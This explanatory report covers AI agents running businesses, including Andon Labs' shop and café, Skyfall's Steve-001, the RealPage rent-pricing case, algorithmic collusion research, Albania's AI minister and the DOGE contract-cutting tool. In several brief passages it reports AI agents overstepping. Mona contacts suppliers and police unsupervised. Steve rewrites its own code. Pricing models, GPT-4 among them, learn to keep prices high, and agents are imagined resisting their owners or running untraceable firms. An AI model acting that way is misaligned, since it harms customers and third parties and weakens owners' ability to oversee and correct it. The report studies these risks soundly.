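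Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner, and that the episode did not show that AI managers are more ruthless. He also told *Inc.* that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals", and that people might not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. The worker kept the job for longer partly because Luna had a poor memory, and a future model may well have a better one.

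Barmann's outlet, SFist, had also reported in April that Luna paid its female employees less. With so few employees, it is hard to tell what caused the difference, but workers need to be able to appeal this kind of decision to someone with authority.

Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," the company wrote when the shop opened, and added, "For now." This guarantee goes further than California law, which requires any employer to pay wages owed and follow the rules on dismissal. It depends on the company valuing the experiment more than the shop's profits. An owner who relied on the shop for income would have cut hours or closed by September. Carson calls Luna a "decent manager" and likes its flexibility about time off. He is probably right, but Luna has never had to choose between keeping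 staff and paying the rent.

### Andon Café

The agent at the café in Stockholm, Mona, has much the same powers. Mona hires staff, orders supplies and deals with suppliers and officials, while baristas make the coffee. A woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby handles the till and technical problems. Petersson says the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

Mona lost money faster than Luna. It started with 300,000 kronor, about $28,000, and had 18,486 kronor left by June, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Some of the money presumably went on opening the café, but sales fell far short of replacing it. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) put sales at just over $5,700 in the first weeks after the mid-April opening.

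Mona's mistakes mostly came from a lack of information about the physical café. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' own list of them. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and 6,000 napkins. Later it booked an event for 150 people without telling the baristas, and arranged a 5 a.m. delivery to a locked door.

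Willison objects that some of these errors took up the time of people who had never agreed to take part. Mona sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it needed to cancel an order. It also sent the police a sketch of the pavement outside, which it had never seen, with an application for outdoor seating. The police returned it for revision. Willison thinks a person should approve any message that affects outsiders. Even this modest requirement would prevent much of what Andon Labs wants to test, which is whether an agent can manage without a person.

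During the experiment, Andon Labs switched the model running Mona from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista whom Mona had hired, noticed that his boss had changed. The earlier Mona was easygoing and would consider an idea without pushing. The new one checks stock down to the last box and asks why a table did not order cinnamon buns. Staff would know if a human manager had been replaced, but Grzelczak had to work out the reason for the change himself.

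### Three online businesses

In November 2026, Skyfall AI, a start-up in San Francisco, introduced Steve-001, a network of AI agents that runs three small digital businesses Skyfall had bought. Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* had reported in July that Skyfall aimed to buy one such business for up to $1 million and double its revenue in six months.

The results are better than Andon's but limited. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue at one business rose by 127.7%. Revenue at another was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it, although a five-year decline had ended. Steve had run the third for only a week. These are Skyfall's own figures for revenue, which a business can raise by spending heavily on advertising. There is also no way to tell what the businesses would have earned under a competent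 human.

Steve plans the work, assigns it to specialised agents, and tests different versions of customer emails. A separate program, the policy engine, checks each proposed action against a list of rules. It can let the action run, let it run and notify the owner, ask the owner for approval, or block it. For example, an owner could allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. Some rules come from the owner and others from the system's experience. Steve may also rewrite its own code within limits the owner sets. In one case, two agents kept passing the same website update back and forth, and one of them lacked the access needed to carry it out. Steve rewrote its code to add a coordinating agent that resolves such conflicts.

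Skyfall says a human owner still sets the direction and makes the critical decisions, but in the same announcement it invites founders to let Steve run their products "100% autonomously". *Beyond the Next Word*, a page by Skyfall investor NextView, described the plan as leaving people to sign legal papers, set up the initial systems and file taxes.

How much control the owner keeps depends on the approval limits, which are likely to rise. An owner who has approved 200 refunds of $40 without finding a mistake has a good reason to raise the limit to $50. She will then see fewer refunds and know less about them when she next considers the limit. The business also has no one like Carson, who can choose not to carry out a foolish instruction. Skyfall was looking for companies run by their owners or a handful of staff, and Stanciuc cites a report that any workers would get a "generous departure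 package".

### Delegation in ordinary companies

Most firms are far from being managed by AI agents. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined how more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing were using generative AI. The researchers interviewed the people who built the tools and the managers and workers who used them. Where companies had introduced the tools, workers increasingly supervised tasks instead of doing them. Some customer service staff, for instance, had stopped talking to customers and oversaw a bot's conversations with them.

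Armstrong and Shah compare this to the machinist who once operated a mill by hand and now watches a computer operate it. They found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs require. Some tools were meant to let novices do expert work, while with others the person checking needed as much expertise as before, or more. The quality of the new jobs varied too. Checking generated text all day can be tedious, but diagnosing faults in a complicated system can be interesting and well paid. Managers had considerable choice over which kind of job they created, which Armstrong and Shah see as grounds for optimism.

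One would expect the shift to supervision early in gradual disempowerment, but also if AI simply became a useful tool. The two would differ in how often supervisors overrule the system and whether they could still do the work without it, but the study measured neither. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi give reasons to worry about both in an August position paper, described in EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). They argue that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that prolonged automation may erode the skills supervision depends on.

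### What company law requires

An AI agent cannot sit on the board of a Delaware corporation, the form that many large US companies take, because directors must be natural persons (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026). Directors owe the company a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and supervise properly. They may delegate daily management, and in practice always do, but they remain responsible for overseeing it.

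These duties ensure there is a person to sue, but do less to ensure that this person exercises judgement. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith and on reasonable information. A director who reads an agent's reports each month and approves its plans would probably satisfy the law, even if she has never rejected one. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) expects that as software takes over more decisions, the manager will come to resemble a trustee who mostly protects property and makes few other decisions.

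The limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible form, may not need a person at all. Its owners, called members, can arrange its management largely as they like in a contract called the operating agreement. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued that this flexibility lets someone create a company with no members. The founder sets up an LLC with herself as the only member. She writes an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software determines, and transfers the software and some money to the company. Then she withdraws. If the agreement provides for the company to continue, it still exists and can own property, sign contracts and go to court.

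The last step, leaving the LLC with no members, is legally doubtful. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argues that in some states this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can replace. Critics answer that no legislature intended this and that a court would refuse to allow it. A founder might try to get around the 90-day rule by setting up two companies, each the sole member of the other, but a judge could object to that too. No court appears to have settled the question.

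Several states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws prevent an AI system from owning property or suing in its own name, but they don't obviously stop Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in it is the company rather than the software. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from serving as company directors, officers or managers. Even under that bill, an AI agent could make every decision while a person or another company held the post.

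### A business that nobody answers for

Such a business could arise without anyone planning it. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter that collects articles from the web, emails them to subscribers, takes payments and pays its own bills. If the record of its owner disappeared, the newsletter would keep running. A company with no members would make this easier, because it could hold the bank account and sign the contract for the servers.

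Owners might also abandon a business deliberately, to avoid tax. Suppose two AI-run services each charge $20 to file a tax return and spend $15 doing it. The one with a known owner pays 21% tax on its $5 profit and keeps $3.95. The other has no known owner, hides its income and pays no tax, so it can cut its price to $18.95 and still keep $3.95. Customers who don't care who owns the service will choose the cheaper one. Competition would then favour the business with no accountable owner, even if its software were no better. The founder might still benefit, as long as the software kept doing what she wanted.

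Anyone the newsletter harmed could sue the company, but could recover no more than the company owned. The same is true of ordinary companies, because limited liability protects shareholders from losing more than they invested. But unlike an ordinary company, the newsletter has no managers who fear prison or personal lawsuits, and no owners who would be sorry to lose their investment.

Arbel and colleagues think AI agents themselves could respond to such penalties. They propose a new legal form, the A-corp, which AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate, so that a victim could trace the action to the company and its owners. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent controlling an A-corp would obey the law to avoid losing them. A-corps that were careless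 about whom they trusted with the certificate would tend to go broke.

This proposal is more convincing on tracing than on deterrence. A fine only deters a manager that remembers the rule and connects the fine with breaking it, and Luna lost track of its own attendance policy within four months. Better agents may do both. But an agent that guards its company's resources because it needs them for its own goals might also resist giving them up to its human owners, so the A-corp would make somebody answerable for the business without ensuring that anyone can control it.

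Fagan would rather find a new owner. If the software runs on a server that one person or firm uses exclusively, he would assign it to them. If it runs on rented cloud servers and nobody can trace the owner, he would give it to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody, and that party would then owe the taxes. If nobody thought this worth doing, the government could offer a bounty. The rule would need limits, because it rewards people for breaking into software, and some of them would be mistaken or dishonest about whether the owner was missing.

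Regulators already have some simpler tools. States can dissolve companies that fail to file reports or to keep a registered agent, the local contact who receives legal papers. Banks must check who their customers are. A 2021 federal law would also have required most small companies to report who owns or controls them, but the Treasury exempted US companies in March 2025. Identity checks can block an AI agent from routine tasks. Mona could apply to the police for outdoor seating only because that form did not require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use for many official services.

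The authorities have plenty of other ways to intervene in a café, since it has a landlord, staff and premises they can inspect. An online business has few of these, but it still needs a payment service, a host for its software and usually a model from one of a handful of developers. A regulator who cannot find the owner can order those suppliers to stop serving the business. This works only if the suppliers are within the regulator's jurisdiction and comply, so an agent running a freely available model on servers abroad would be much harder to stop.

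## RealPage: software that set rents for competing landlords

RealPage, a Texas software company, recommends rents to competing landlords, whereas Andon Labs' agents each set prices for a single shop or café. In 2023 RealPage's pricing programs covered nearly one in four US apartments in buildings with five or more units, according to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). The programs raised landlords' income partly because their recommendations overrode the decisions of staff who used to set rents, and probably also because they weakened competition between buildings. Since 2025, legal settlements have stopped most of the sharing of private data used for the recommendations, but competing landlords can still use the same software.

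### How the program arrived at a rent

RealPage drew on records from other software that landlords already used to manage leases and collect payments. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a court filing explaining the federal government's settlement with the company, says RealPage took rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and the replies to them, and forecasts of how many apartments would be occupied. RealPage's models used such data to predict how likely a prospective tenant was to apply and how likely a current one was to renew. The main program, first sold as YieldStar and later as AI Revenue Management, combined these predictions with information about nearby competitors to recommend a rent for each floor plan and a price for each apartment. Rivals' private data affected these recommendations, although a landlord could not look up what a particular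 rival charged.

The department also alleged that the program's built-in limits pushed rents up. The program used competitors' data to work out a floor and a ceiling for each rent. If these were $1,400 and $1,700, the program would not recommend less than $1,400 no matter how weak demand was, but it could recommend more than $1,700 when demand was strong.

Staff could reject a recommendation, but the software's design made this tedious. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, which drew on the government's complaint, a manager had to give a business reason for each rejection and repeat the process for every floor plan in the building. RealPage also pressed landlords to turn on a setting that accepted recommendations automatically.

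Sources disagree about how often landlords accepted the software's recommendations. Former RealPage employees told ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation that investigated the company in 2022, that landlords adopted as many as 90% of them. The government's complaint put the figure at 40% to 50%. The lower figure could understate the software's influence, because a manager who raises the rent by $140 instead of the recommended $150 counts as having rejected the recommendation.

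### What leasing agents used to do

Before the software, leasing agents phoned nearby buildings to ask what they charged, then guessed at the right rent. They bargained with tenants and cut the rent when an apartment stood empty. Jeffrey Roper, who helped develop YieldStar, told ProPublica that agents were often peers of the people they rented to and had "way too much empathy". This was one reason his team wanted to move pricing decisions off-site.

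During an early trial of YieldStar in Houston, leasing staff wanted to discount some townhouses because building work had closed the street behind them. The program suggested raising the rents instead, and the townhouses let for much more than the staff had expected. The owner, Camden Property Trust, adopted the program. Its tenant turnover rose by about 15 percentage points in 2006, but its revenue grew by 7.4%. Camden's chief executive later put the net gain from "driving revenue and pushing people out" at $10 million. When ProPublica reminded him of the remark, he said it sounded awful and did not reflect how he sees renters now.

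RealPage also taught landlords to tolerate empty apartments. Its chief executive told investors in 2017 about a large client that had aimed to keep 97% or 98% of its apartments occupied. With YieldStar, the client aimed for 95%, and its revenue rose by 3% to 4%. For example, a building that lets 98 of its 100 apartments at $1,500 a month earns $147,000 a month. To earn 3% more with only 95 let, it has to raise the average rent to about $1,594, so the remaining tenants pay about 6% more.

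Tenants had some implicit control over rents as long as the people who set them worried about empty apartments. YieldStar reduced that worry and moved decisions from agents who met tenants to managers who did not. Some staff still resisted. Nicole Lott, a property manager near Dallas, told ProPublica that after the program's steep increases "leasing slowed down to a crawl". She and her colleagues asked for a review, and the landlord raised rents more gradually.

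### Why two landlords might hold rents up

A landlord who raises rents alone takes a risk, since tenants can move next door. Price collusion reduces that risk, whether landlords agree on prices or learn not to undercut one another. Suppose two landlords each own 100 similar apartments and can charge either $1,500 or $1,600 a month. Their running costs are the same at either rent. Each cell in the table gives landlord A's monthly income, then landlord B's.

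| | B charges $1,500 | B charges $1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $1,500** | $142,500 and $142,500 (95 let each) | $150,000 and $137,600 (100 and 86 let) |
| **A charges $1,600** | $137,600 and $150,000 (86 and 100 let) | $147,200 and $147,200 (92 let each) |

Whatever B does, A earns more this month by charging $1,500, and the same is true for B. So each earns $142,500, although each would earn $147,200 if they could trust each other to charge more.

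Landlords meet this choice every month, which makes restraint easier. If A undercuts B, it gains $2,800 at first. But if B responds by charging $1,500 from then on, A loses $4,700 in every later month. Let *δ* be the value that A puts today on a dollar it will receive next month. Then A does better by keeping the rent high if

$$\frac{147{,}200}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 150{,}000 + \frac{142{,}500\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

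which holds when *δ* is at least about 0.37. Almost any business values next month's money more than that. In practice the difficulty is noticing that a rival has cut its rent, especially if it does so privately by offering a free month, and agreeing on what the high rent should be.

A shared program could remove both difficulties. It has data on the rents that tenants actually pay, and it could recommend $1,600 to both landlords, the rent that a single owner of both buildings would charge. Each landlord could still override the program and undercut the other, so settings that discourage overriding help to keep both rents high.

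The arrangement could work without landlords becoming greedier. But according to the Department of Justice, which sued RealPage and six large landlords, people at rival firms also coordinated directly. The department says a revenue director at Willow Bridge asked a counterpart at Greystar, the country's largest property manager, for the limits Greystar used to accept the software's recommendations automatically, and the counterpart shared them.

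### How much rents rose

RealPage promised in its marketing that clients could "outperform the market 3% to 7%". That is evidence of higher revenue, but better forecasts could raise revenue without collusion.

The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordination alone cost tenants $70 a month for each apartment whose landlord used the software, or 4% of the rent. The total for 2023 was $3.8 billion. Its economists estimated how sensitive tenants were to rents, calculated the rents that would maximise the combined profits of all landlords using the same program, and subtracted the rents that would maximise each landlord's profit separately. They assumed that landlords were coordinating, so the estimate is not evidence that they were. They also had data only for whole metropolitan areas. The estimate excludes any rent increases in buildings that don't use the software, whose owners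 can charge more when their rivals do.

Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Richmond renters* (2025) reported that RealPage's spokeswoman called the analysis "riddled with flawed assumptions" and complained that the council had never contacted the company.

The assumption of coordination rests on *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026), which covers over 37,000 buildings between 2005 and 2019. In the recession after 2008, landlords who used pricing software charged less than those who didn't and filled more of their apartments. This supports RealPage's claim that its software lowers rents when demand falls. In the recovery, the same landlords charged more than those without the software and had more empty apartments.

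Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods within the same city. Where more landlords used the software, its users charged higher rents and let fewer apartments. Higher running costs might explain this, but better forecasting alone would not, because strong demand should raise both rents and occupancy. To separate costs from coordination, they modelled how tenants choose apartments in ten cities. Each theory of how landlords behave implies a running cost for an apartment at a given rent. If that cost varies with something that should affect only demand, the theory is probably wrong. The test favoured joint profit-seeking over competition among landlords who used the same program, but not among those who used different programs. The model implied a cost to tenants of $53 a month per apartment, across more than 4.2 million apartments. Calder-Wang and Kim add that this is "not forensic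 evidence of collusion or price fixing".

The contrast between programs suggests that the software did more than help each landlord price better, since that benefit should not depend on whether neighbours had bought the same brand.

Majidzadeh, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Alleged ‘Algorithmic Collusion’ In Rental Housing*, were more cautious. They paired 5,089 buildings run by companies accused in the lawsuits with similar buildings run by others, and found that rents were $0.23 per square foot higher in the accused companies' buildings. That is $184 a month for an 800-square-foot apartment, which seems far too much to attribute to the software. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in quality that the data missed. They also looked at 2017, when RealPage bought Lease Rent Options, the main competing program. They reasoned that if coordination raised rents,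 rents should have risen faster in cities where the merger put more landlords under one supplier, but they found no consistent effect.

That finding would be stronger evidence if the merger had pooled the two programs' data. RealPage said in 2024, in a disclosure that Calder-Wang and Kim quote, that neither program had access to the other's database. Landlords on different programs were therefore no more connected after the merger than before, so the test provides little evidence about landlords who shared one program all along.

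RealPage says that landlords are free to reject its recommendations and that its software gives priority to a building's own supply and demand. Even if both claims are true, the software could still weaken competition, because recommendations affect rents if landlords follow them often enough.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

RealPage's employees designed one program and persuaded competing landlords to use it. Economists have found that separate programs can reach high prices even when they share no data or supplier.

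Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two simple learning programs sell to simulated customers. Each program kept an estimate, *Q*, of how much profit a price *p* would eventually bring, given the prices *s* that both sellers had charged in the previous round. After each round it revised the estimate:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

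Here *π* is the profit just earned, *s′* is the latest pair of prices, and *α* sets how quickly the program learns. The last term is the best profit it now expects from later rounds. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. Nothing in the formula refers to an agreement, and the programs could not communicate.

The programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring. In the example of the two landlords, 85% would mean each earned about $146,500 instead of $142,500. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both prices then climbed back over several rounds. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which keeps prices high.

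However, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to learn, which would take a landlord who changed rents daily over 2,300 years. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program might then not cope with a real competitor. Prices also depend on how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that prices came much closer to competitive levels when programs also learned from the profits they would have made at prices they had not tried.

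German petrol stations offer the best evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. No public list showed which stations had bought it, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) identified likely buyers from sudden changes in how often and how quickly stations changed their prices. These stations' profit margins rose by about 9% on average, but only if they had a competitor nearby. In places with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it.

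If the software had only improved forecasts, a station with no competitors should have gained too. The delay is also consistent with programs taking time to learn not to undercut competitors. But the economists could not inspect the software, and they may have misidentified some of the stations that bought it.

Language models reach high prices much sooner. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a similar market and told it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. Within 300 rounds, pairs of models were charging well above the competitive price, and the models often wrote in their plans about avoiding a price war. Prices fell when the researchers reminded the models that a lower price usually sells more, but they stayed above the competitive level. The agents in Andon Labs' simulations could form cartels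 more easily because they could write to one another.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that prices can settle near the monopoly level even when neither seller's program punishes anyone. This can happen when one seller uses any of a large class of standard learning methods and a second does the best it can against that program. A regulator therefore could not rely on looking for threats in the code to detect such behaviour.

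### The lawsuits and settlements

Roper had worked on airline pricing software in the 1980s, and the Department of Justice later accused eight airlines of using shared systems to fix fares. The department had an early chance to intervene with RealPage in 2017, when the company was buying its main competitor, but it allowed the purchase after months of review. Few tenants knew the software existed, so they had little reason to complain about it.

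This changed in October 2022, when ProPublica published its investigation. The first tenants sued within three days, and by April 2023 a federal court had combined 20 such cases. Washington, D.C., and Arizona then filed their own suits. In August 2024 the Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, and in January 2025 they added the six landlords as defendants.

The Justice Department announced a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. The company agreed to follow the terms without waiting for a judge to approve them. The terms last for seven years, though the government can end them after four, and a monitor checks compliance for at least three years.

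| Practice | Under the federal terms |
|---|---|
| Using rivals' private data to recommend a rent | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| Contacting rivals to collect private data on rents | Banned |
| Discussing pricing strategy at RealPage's meetings for landlords | Banned |
| Limits that restrict price cuts more than increases | Banned |
| Making it hard to reject a recommendation | Banned |
| Automatic acceptance | Allowed if each landlord sets its own limits |
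| Training models on rivals' private data | Allowed if the data are at least 12 months old and not from current leases |
| Recommending rents to competitors from public data | Allowed |

RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement, Newsday reported. Critics quoted by Common Dreams called it a "sham settlement", arguing that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. The ban on private data removes most of the problem if the software worked because it used the rents that rivals' tenants actually paid. But if landlords only needed a common method for choosing rents, advertised rents may be enough to keep them coordinated.

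A court has approved tenants' settlements with RealPage and landlords, worth nearly $360 million in total, Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The fund covers people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Spread over 4.2 million apartments, it comes to about $86 per apartment for the seven years, before any legal fees. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate implies a cost of $636 per apartment each year. Even if the true cost was a tenth of that, the fund would return only about a fifth of it.

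State and local penalties were much smaller. Blackstone's subsidiary LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. Brown (2026), in *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*, reported that two landlords in Washington, D.C. agreed to pay $1.4 million and change how they set rents. Two more landlords there then settled for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. Landlords may well have kept most of what they gained, in which case the penalties alone would not deter others.

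### Laws on pricing algorithms

The Sherman Act, the main federal law against price-fixing, requires an agreement between competitors, and buying the same software may not amount to one. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing program, which did not pool their confidential data.

Some cities and states have therefore written their own rules. San Francisco banned rent-setting software that uses competitors' private data in 2024, and Philadelphia and Minneapolis passed bans soon after. New York's law, in force since December 2025, goes further than the federal settlement by covering software that combines data from several landlords to recommend rents, even if those data are public. California's law took effect in January 2026 and applies to every industry. It bars competitors from using a common pricing algorithm as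 part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bars anyone from coercing a business into adopting the recommended price. Colorado's legislature also passed a ban, but the governor vetoed it in 2025.

RealPage sued Berkeley, California, and then New York State over their stricter rules, arguing that a recommended rent is speech protected by the Constitution. If courts accept this argument, it could also limit how legislators can regulate automated advice in other industries.

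### Old motives and new means

Landlords wanted higher rents long before RealPage, and some of their methods also predate the software. Agents already phoned rivals to ask about their rents. Early in the twentieth century, lumber companies shared information and urged one another to produce less. Landlords who leave apartments empty to support rents are doing something similar. The software mostly did what its owners and buyers wanted, so the case fits the claim that automation can worsen harms that institutions already reward. Part of the extra income came from raising rents that a sympathetic or nervous agent would have left alone, which a single landlord could do without collusion.

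The software let more landlords than before coordinate rents without having to trust or even know one another. Fifty firms that met to fix rents would struggle to agree, and one would probably cheat or talk, but firms that use the same program need only follow its recommendations. Calder-Wang and Kim found evidence that landlords coordinate with users of the same program but not with users of other programs, which suggests that the shared software caused much of the coordination.

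The pressure to automate also differed from the kind that Kulveit and colleagues emphasise, in which automated firms undercut those that keep human reviewers. RealPage's clients gained by charging more, so a landlord who preferred human judgement could still compete. Tami Drougas manages a Seattle building without pricing software because she thinks it "takes the humanity out of what we do". She raised one tenant's rent by about 4% when a couple in a nearby building, whose owner used YieldStar, faced a 33% increase. Drougas told ProPublica that her tenants move out less often, which keeps her costs down. High rents elsewhere also make her building easier to fill, so she is under little competitive pressure to adopt the software.

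Tenants won changes through the press and the courts, but only about twenty years after RealPage began developing YieldStar. Their lawyers had plenty of evidence, because executives had boasted on video about rent increases and landlords had met to discuss prices. If two landlords used separate programs that learned not to undercut each other, there would be much less evidence, and California's rule on common algorithms would not obviously apply.

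## Albania's AI minister and the US government's contract-cutting tool

In 2025 the governments of Albania and the United States each gave AI a role in deciding how to spend public money. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made a chatbot called Diella the minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. In the United States, a government engineer wrote a program that marked more than 2,000 Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) contracts for cancellation. Diella has had little visible effect on procurement. The American program gave officials a list to work from, but they seem to have rejected or ignored most of it.

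### A minister with little to do

Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. It helped people find documents and navigate the site, according to *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, a note by the law firm Akin. In September, Rama gave it responsibility for all public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

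In a tender, officials decide what to buy, set the conditions for bidders, check and score the bids, and sign a contract with the winner. AI could help at any of these stages, but nobody has shown publicly that Diella does. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that Rama said Diella would "eventually" help to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT expert, told the German broadcaster DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

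In October 2026, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, was still announcing the start of AI in procurement. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported that it would begin that autumn. An undated government announcement, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, sets the target for autumn "next year", which could mean 2027. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported that by mid-November Diella had presented a new system of centralised purchasing in a video message. Rama had also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. Diella's visible work as minister has mostly been presenting a reform on video, which is a spokesperson's job.

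Charter 97, a Belarusian news site, reports that experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations concluded in December 2025 that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Ibrahimaj's announcement ten months later, unless the experts were counting simpler help with paperwork. Records of what Diella did in particular tenders would settle the question.

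Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, so Akin describes the appointment as symbolic. The president's decree made the prime minister, Rama, responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. In practice, a bidder who objected to one of Diella's decisions would be objecting to a decision by Rama. No court appears to have ruled on whether the arrangement is lawful.

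### The agency behind Diella

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026). AKSHI runs the state's digital infrastructure and still oversees Diella. It answers directly to the prime minister's office, according to *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* in The Albanian Mechanism, a critical newsletter.

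In December 2025 Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people, including AKSHI's director and deputy director, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Politiko, an Albanian news site, reported that one suspect's companies had received 2.1 billion lek, about €23 million, from the agency. Koha, a newspaper in Kosovo, reported in January that the director and her deputy were under house arrest but that prosecutors had not yet formally charged them, whereas The Albanian Mechanism says the director was indicted. The investigation was still open in September, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

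Rama told AKSHI's staff that the agency could not claim to be "beyond investigation", according to a transcript from the Albanian Government. In the same speech, he said the chipmaker Nvidia was ready to become a partner for Diella.

None of the reported accusations is that anyone tampered with Diella, but they matter because a program that cannot take a bribe still applies rules that people write. Suppose a ministry wants to repair a bridge, and three firms bid €10 million, €8.5 million and €8 million. A bribed official has added a condition that bidders must have repaired three bridges of the same type in the past five years, which only the firm bidding €10 million has done. A program that applies the conditions correctly will reject the other two firms and award the contract for €2 million more than the lowest bid.

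If the program also wrote the conditions, a dishonest firm would have reason to bribe whoever maintained the program, and might need to corrupt only one agency instead of officials in a dozen ministries. But one set of instructions is easier to audit than the private reasoning of many officials. Investigators could run old tenders through the program, changing one detail at a time, to see whether it favoured a particular firm. They could do this only if someone outside the prime minister's office had access to the program and its records.

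### Why governments want to automate spending decisions

Albania has good reasons not to trust officials with public contracts. In October 2025 prosecutors indicted the deputy prime minister, alleging that she manipulated the tender for a €190 million road tunnel, according to International IDEA's *SPAK indicts Deputy PM Balluku over alleged tender equality violations* (2025). A human minister might favour a friend's company, so it is reasonable to want a system with no personal ties to bidders.

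The VA, which provides health care to more than 9 million veterans, has long struggled to manage its purchasing, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. GAO cites a 2015 independent review that found the department's supply chain too complex and full of duplication. The department also takes an average of 130 days to decide a disability claim, so a veteran waiting for money might reasonably prefer a quick automated decision with a right of appeal.

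President Trump's order of February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. At half an hour each, reading them would take 38,000 hours, or a month's work for nearly 240 people. The department employed almost 500,000 people, so it could in principle have found enough readers, though far fewer of its staff understand contracts. Sahil Lavingia, the engineer who wrote the program, told ProPublica (2025) that nobody could do the review by hand in the time allowed, and that even with code "it's not really possible".

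### How the program judged a contract

Lavingia worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. He had founded a small e-commerce company but had no experience in government or health care. He started at the VA on 17 March 2025 and finished a first version of the program the next day, using AI to write some of the code.

The program sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract, only a few pages, to a language model twice. The first pass was to extract details such as the supplier and the total value, and the second was to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. He used an older OpenAI model because the department already had a contract for it.

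ProPublica obtained the code and the list of marked contracts, and asked experts on AI and procurement to examine them. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of part of that work, includes the instructions Lavingia gave the model. These are the main ones:

| Type of contract | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse | Keep |
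| Necessary consultants whom VA staff could not replace | Keep |
| Maintenance of critical medical equipment | Keep |
| Audits and safety inspections | Keep |
| Anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" | Cancel |
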